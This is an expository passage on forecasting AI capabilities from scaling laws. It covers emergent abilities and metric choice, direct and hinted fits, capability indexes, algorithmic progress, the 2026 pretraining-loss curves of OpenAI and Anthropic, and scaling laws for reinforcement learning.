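The method can fail when the link between answer loss and accuracy changes. In a multiple-choice test, the model has to give the correct answer a higher probability than each wrong one. Suppose a model answers correctly by giving the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. A larger model gives the correct option 0.40 but one wrong option 0.45. Its answer loss is lower, but it gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained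 Elusive?* (2025) examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and identified these shifts among wrong answers as a main reason accuracy is harder to predict than loss.

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, let models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters retrieve passages from a collection of documents. Retrieval improved the probability of the correct answer most in small models, but it improved multiple-choice accuracy most in large ones. Someone forecasting accuracy from answer loss would therefore wrongly expect small models to benefit most from retrieval.

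### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it, a test quoted in *Emergence* (2025). They called these abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes multi-step reasoning and translation after seeing a few examples among them. Wei and colleagues also argued, in a passage quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), that these abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating the improvement of small models, because small models lack them.

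Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Success on a 10-token answer | Success on a 100-token answer |
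|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily down the table, while success on the long answer stays near zero for three rows and then jumps to 37%. A smooth improvement in the model can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score, and giving partial credit would make the jump disappear. The calculation also explains why jumps tend to come later for tasks with long answers.

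It does not show when the jump will come. If a model's success rate is 0.003%, a researcher who tests it on 1,000 questions would probably see no correct answers, and could not distinguish it from a model that will never learn the task. The researcher could measure accuracy per token instead, but that requires a reference answer and a very precise forecast. For a 100-token answer, forecasting a per-token accuracy of 0.98 when the true value is 0.99 gives a predicted success rate of 13% instead of 37%.

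Real errors are not independent either. A model that misreads a question will get many tokens wrong, while one that writes out its reasoning may correct an earlier mistake. The n that fits the data can therefore differ from the number of tokens in the answer, and a researcher who chooses n after seeing the jump has explained the jump but not predicted it. The all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters to someone who needs working code, because a program with one wrong token often does not run.

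The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including the loss on individual examples and the model's internal representations during a single training run. In 2024, Du and colleagues linked some jumps to a threshold in pretraining loss, where models made no progress on a task until their loss fell below it. Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right about many of the reported jumps, but performance can still change abruptly when the metric is smooth.

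### Clean trends in a minority of tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, related a model's error rate to its loss L with a simple formula:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The formula worked well for error averaged over many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of that study's 46 tasks separately and found that only 18 (39%) followed a clean trend. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or suddenly improved. An average can hide these differences because a task that gets worse may offset one that improves unusually fast.

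Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training dataset looked better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web collection RedPajama scored higher at a given loss than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored higher. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve with loss measured on C4 but separate curves with loss measured on code. Plotting scores against one validation loss is therefore an unreliable way to compare two training datasets.

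Whether performance followed a clear trend also depended on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of another project that had used some of the same datasets and tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell with scale in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second. The projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss to show it.

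Lourie and colleagues point out that a better formula cannot repair a trend that changes direction with the experimental set-up. But the BoolQ case shows that some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. The 39% figure covers one collection of tasks and one set of models, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say that better methods may overcome the problem.

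### Direct fits

The main reply came from a team at Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the answer loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

The ten-token example suggests why this form might work. If Q = pⁿ, then −log Q is n times the loss per token. When that loss falls as a power law with no floor, so does −log Q, and a longer answer increases only A. But real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and Krajewski and colleagues do not claim to have a theory that explains the formula.

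Suppose α is 0.3. Ten times the compute then halves −log Q, so the new accuracy is the square root of the old one. A model that starts at 1% accuracy reaches 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with four successive tenfold increases in compute. With a tenth of the starting compute, its accuracy would be 0.01%. The formula is smooth, but on a test with a few hundred questions the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

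The team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted each law to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as many. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero.

| Method | Average relative error on the larger runs |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% |
| Direct fit with a bend in the curve | 2.7% |
| Two steps, with an S-curve | 6.4% |
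| Two steps, with a straight line | 6.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step errors to compounding, since a mistake in the first step feeds into the second. This is plausible but may not fully explain them, because the two-step fits also described the smaller runs slightly less well on average. The table's 2.0% also makes the direct law look more accurate than it is across all 12 benchmarks, where separate results give an average error of 4.7%. Those errors range from 0.6% on one set of science questions to 13.4% on a coding test, with 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The six multiple-choice tests average 1.9%, so the table probably covers mostly those.

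These results are more compatible with those of Lourie, Hu and Cho than the two titles suggest. The Apple team used one training recipe, one data mix and 20 tokens per parameter, and excluded from its fits any run scoring less than 5 points above chance. Those choices remove many of the conditions under which Lourie and colleagues found irregular trends. When the Apple team trained on C4 alone, which contains little maths or code, scores on general-knowledge tests still followed the law, but maths and coding scores stayed near chance. The direct method can therefore predict how far an ability will rise once it has begun to appear, provided the recipe stays the same, but it has not been shown to predict when an ability will first appear.

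*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a direct fit on Pythia, an open family of models. Forecasts for the 12-billion-parameter model were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, rather than fitting a fixed formula, to predict how task scores will change. It reports that this works better, even for model families the network was not trained on.

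### Making a hard test easier

The hardest case for all these methods is a benchmark on which every small model scores near zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by giving the models hints. A model is shown part of a worked solution or a solution with some words hidden, or a stronger model influences its choice of each token. With enough help, even weak models score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help.

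The team fits accuracy with an S-curve that has a floor and a ceiling. The curve's input is a weighted sum of log compute and hint level, so a bigger hint has the same effect as some amount of extra compute. Setting the hint level to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

They tried this on Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K. Without hints, all the models below 10²² FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest, at 10²³ FLOPs, scored 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest model. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points, because most of them still scored near zero. The hinted fit came within 3 points using only the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

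This is the best evidence so far that researchers can forecast an ability before it appears. The team needed several training runs at most of the budgets; with one run at each, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The most accurate version also needs a stronger model that uses the same tokeniser and already does well on the test. Such a model is available to someone studying small models, but not for a task that no existing model can do. The simpler hints need only worked solutions. In tests of those hints, the ordinary fit was sometimes far off. Using the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, it predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on a maths competition, but the model scored 12%. The forecast that used hints missed by 3 points.

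Marin had used a different method for its own forecasts of GSM8K and two other benchmarks, combining its compute law with a fit of accuracy against loss from other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that the Delphi models scored too close to chance to show how loss relates to accuracy.

### Learning from models that already exist

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto developed this idea in 2024 as observational scaling laws, which need no new training runs. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the researchers took the benchmark scores of 77 published models and used principal component analysis to find the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. They treated a model's values on these combinations as its capabilities.

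The forecast then combines two relations. Within a family such as Llama 2, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a different line for each family. An S-curve shared by all the families maps capability to the score on a new task, so one fit can use data from families that gain capability from compute at different rates. This method predicted scores more accurately than fits to compute or parameter count alone, including on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

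The method needs scores for nearly every model on the same benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues' table had less than 5% of its entries missing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a broader collection with 77% of its entries missing, so it had to fill in the gaps before applying the method.

A capability index avoids that problem by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a statistical model similar to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. Each AI model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score depends on the gap between capability and difficulty. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values), a model at 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50% and one at 150 would score 73%.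 The index can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks each was tested on.

Epoch AI publishes such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162 (90% interval 159 to 166). An index is easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark, which stops being informative once models approach full marks. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning for any particular task, so a forecaster still needs an S-curve to convert the index into a task score.

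Both approaches assume that future models will resemble past ones. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that model families respond differently to size and data for reasons that outsiders cannot observe directly. A forecaster doesn't know the starting point or slope of a new family's line until someone has tested several of its models.

A new kind of training can cause a larger forecasting error. Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The best non-reasoning model that month scored 133. Adding 6 points a year would have given a forecast of 143 for June 2026, almost 20 points below Claude Fable 5's score. Scores can rise this way with little extra pretraining compute. DeepSeek-R1 started from the same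 pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3 and gained its reasoning ability mainly from reinforcement learning, but it scored 140, while V3 scored 133.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allow for differences in post-training by estimating the highest scores, instead of the average, that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. Their estimate gives a developer a better idea of what good post-training can achieve with a given pretrained model, but it goes out of date when someone finds a better method.

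## Forecasting capabilities from compute

A fitted law turns compute into a loss, but a forecaster usually wants to know when models will be able to do something, such as write a research paper. That takes an argument with four premises:

1. Training compute will grow at a known rate.
2. The law relating compute to loss will keep holding for much larger runs.
3. Training methods will stay the same or improve at a steady rate.
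4. A given loss will bring a given level of capability.

Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum discussion from the time of Grok 4, predicted that this trend would last until 2026, when companies would finish their first one-gigawatt data centres. Further growth depends on whether developers keep paying for larger ones.

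### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, uses a loss law rather than benchmarks to estimate training compute. It estimates the compute needed to train a model whose writing a reader could not tell from a person's over a long text, such as a scientific paper. Such a model could in effect write the paper, and so do the work of a human author.

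The method relies on the excess loss, L − E. Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely a person is to write each token, and how likely the model is. Each token of a human text then moves the judge's log odds towards "human" by L − E on average. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs log odds of ln 9, or 2.2:

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the best model for 10²⁴ FLOPs has an excess loss of 0.142, so the ideal judge needs only about 15 tokens to detect it. To go undetected for 10,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss about 650 times smaller. Real readers are much worse at detection, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor for how much more text a person needs.

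The table uses a slowdown of 50 for illustration. The last column starts from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in July 2025 and assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and methods stay the same.

| Judge and text length | Loss law | Compute required (FLOPs) | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge, 10,000 tokens | Refitted | 6 × 10³⁹ | 2044 |
| 50 times slower, 10,000 tokens | Refitted | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 2030 |
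| 50 times slower, 10,000 tokens | As published in 2022 | 1.7 × 10³² | 2033 |
| 50 times slower, 100,000 tokens | Refitted | 7 × 10³⁵ | 2038 |

Barnett and Besiroglu used the published constants because the correction came out a year later. The error in those constants alone changes the compute requirement by a factor of a hundred. The slowdown factor matters even more, because the required compute grows as the ratio of text length to slowdown, raised to the power 5.6.

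Researchers also could not confirm from the loss alone that a model had reached the target. Reaching the target in the second row requires an excess loss of about 0.011, which is less than the standard error of the floor E in the refitted law (0.03).

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper bound on training compute, because developers may find a way to train a useful model that takes less compute than making it imitate people perfectly. For example, a model can be excellent at proving theorems even if readers can tell within a paragraph that a person didn't write its text. The bound applies only to work that a person could do by producing text, and only if the scaling law holds when extrapolated that far.

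The dates are also based on the methods of 2022. If better methods had cut the compute needed by a factor of three every year since the Chinchilla paper, the date in the second row would move from 2030 to early 2027.

### Measuring better methods

A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same result. Davidson uses invented numbers to show how an AI company might measure it. The company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOPs one year and, using improved methods, 3 × 10²⁵ the next. It then uses the old methods' scaling curve to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the new model. If the estimate is 10²⁶ FLOPs, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

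Some improvements help more in larger runs, so the measured gain depends on the scale of the comparison. If the company also trains a model with the new methods and only 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match it, the gain at that scale is a factor of 2.5. Davidson recommends this second calculation for estimating how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing.

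The larger figure is appropriate for a forecast in which compute keeps growing. But the forecast's assumptions about compute and methods then depend on each other, because the measured gains from better methods will shrink if growth in compute slows.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the best-known historical estimate of algorithmic progress. They collected more than 200 published results on standard text datasets from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a loss law in which parameters and data become more effective each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Compounded over five years, the gains at the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 200.

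The fit also assumes smooth progress and the same gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the second assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

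Most of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the two designs had different scaling exponents, so the advantage of transformers grew with compute. If, for illustration, excess loss fell as C^−0.15 for LSTMs and C^−0.178 for transformers, every thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the efficiency gain by 3.6. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the largest scale. Much of that figure rests on extrapolating the two curves well beyond the models they trained.

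Patel and Han ran an experiment that separated the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public text collection, from OpenWebText's roughly 9 billion tokens to the far larger and more carefully filtered Ultra-FineWeb. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Because the training data varied, comparing losses on one fixed text would have been unfair, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

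At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they cut the compute needed 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That rate is well below Ho and colleagues' average, though the two studies measured different things.

Gundlach's results suggest that the model gain is so small partly because the experiment used less than a millionth of Llama 3 405B's compute. Patel and Han add that much model research made larger runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that this does not show up as a compute saving at small scale. The data gain may shrink in large models, which can learn from poorer text without learning less from the rest. The experiment also left out synthetic data, which developers use widely.

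No single yearly rate describes progress in methods. A forecaster who multiplies fivefold yearly growth in compute by a threefold yearly gain in efficiency is using an efficiency rate measured mostly on older designs, during a decade when training runs were growing very quickly.

### The loss records of 2026

Cotra and Denain, working for METR, fitted a trend to the losses of 13 base models (models before post-training) that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. They left out an unreleased model that OpenAI also plotted. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The recent rate is four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

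Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began to produce major mathematical results at a loss of 0.76. Getting from there to the 0.68 to 0.70 range would take about five or six months at the recent rate of decline, or roughly three to four years at the old rate. A passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* shows that Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear in that range. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which past abilities would arrive at which loss.

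A standard loss law would predict that loss falls by less each year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that excess loss shrinks by 25% a year. An excess of 0.40 would fall by 0.10 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.056 in the third. For the yearly drop to get larger, compute or efficiency gains would have to grow faster than before.

How much faster depends on the loss floor, which OpenAI has not published. The next table starts from a loss of 0.90 and uses the Chinchilla exponent, which may not suit OpenAI's code or current methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods.

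| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute at 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 61-fold |

If the loss floor is 0.5, the recent rate of improvement is about what fivefold growth in compute and a threefold efficiency gain would produce. The three years before 2026, when the loss hardly moved, would then be the puzzling period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. If the floor is 0.6, the recent rate would be extraordinarily fast.

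**Delayed scale-up** fits the flat years well. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw points out that OpenAI was widely reported to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports a similar remark from Brockman about GPT-5.5. Once OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, it would have had far more compute available than its last successful large run had used. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which leaves time for one or two larger runs, perhaps overlapping. gw presents delayed scale-up as the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it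 out.

Better methods are partly the same explanation, since two years of research would include many of them. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of extra compute. If the old and new models fell on one curve, extra compute would explain the drop, whereas any gap between the old curve and new models below it would be due to better methods.

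**AI-assisted research** would matter most for the future, because it could keep speeding up. The public evidence for it is thin. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it investigated this for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. At OpenAI, two years of work that came together in March 2026 must have begun when coding agents were far weaker, though AI assistance could still have sped up the later models.

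A measurement artefact is also possible. If OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokeniser after GPT-4, the early years could look too flat, but that alone could not have caused a drop that began in 2026. Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at much else. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested open models on code, web text and a mixed collection, all published after the models' training data, and found that losses on the three correlated strongly. This makes the second explanation less likely, but does not rule out an effect specific to OpenAI's own code.

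It seems most likely that developers delayed scaling up while a backlog of better methods accumulated. This explains both the flat years and the drop without assuming a new cause. It also implies that the recent rate may not last, since a developer can use up a backlog only once.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years. This fits a delay specific to OpenAI better than a cause that affected the whole industry at once. A shared cause is still possible, because Anthropic's curve also seemed to steepen.

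The two companies' numbers are not comparable. Each used its own test data, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser cuts text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss per token. An outsider can learn something only from the shapes of the curves, and even those may differ because the test sets differ.

Two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, show no break at the time of the break in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning. Benchmarks that don't limit output length reward this skill, but the loss does not measure it. OpenAI's models might have gained mostly from longer reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining since, so that their overall capability kept rising at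 a steady pace. METR labels the note a hypothesis and reviewed it less thoroughly than its reports.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Forecasts based on pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the two models less than a year apart, while models without reasoning training were gaining six points a year and would have taken nearly four years to gain the same 22 points.

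Ivanov measured the same effect across 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress did not depend on lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this share is similar for closed models. The share could also change if developers put more effort into post-training because pretraining had become harder or restricted.

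Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the loss data doesn't count against it, because post-training doesn't change the base model's loss.

A forecast therefore needs a separate law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R:

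R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ the pass rate before this training and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is then 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 60% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 points, and the third adds only 3.

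The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. Some choices in the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only changed how quickly the model approached it. A recipe that looks best in a short run can therefore do worse than others in a long one.

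This is good evidence that a developer can predict the rest of a run it has already started, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast frontier capabilities. It is weaker there because a doubling of compute is a short extrapolation, the test problems resembled the training problems, and a new recipe or a better base model can have a different ceiling.

Later runs do not show how soon the ceiling matters. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps, and shows such climbs on maths and coding tests. In a log-linear climb, each doubling of training adds about the same number of points. These climbs could also be the middle of an S-curve, which is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, as in the example above. On any one test, a log-linear climb also has to end by 100%.

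Reinforcement-learning compute may have grown unusually fast only because it started so low. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase the former a hundredfold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, unless the developer takes compute away from pretraining. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made this argument in 2025 and suggested that, if the boost from this growth ended soon, it would move the longer-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

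Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures after reasoning models appeared, with a one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

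A forum comment on METR's assessment of Anthropic, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the frontier did not speed up twice. This explanation is simpler than attributing OpenAI's speedup to reasoning training and Anthropic's to AI-assisted research. However, the data for a single company are sparse, and the timing alone cannot rule out AI assistance.

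### How loss-based forecasts would have fared

Capability forecasts based on pretraining loss would have been too low in 2025 and too high in 2026. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely moved during 2025, yet reasoning models advanced quickly. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but broad capability indexes kept to their existing trend.

Epoch AI's test of forecasting curves points to the same weakness. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked them against later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best overall on the three measures that accelerated. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before the first of them came out. Predicting faster progress in every forecast would not fix this, because a period in which a new method took hold is a poor guide to a period without one.
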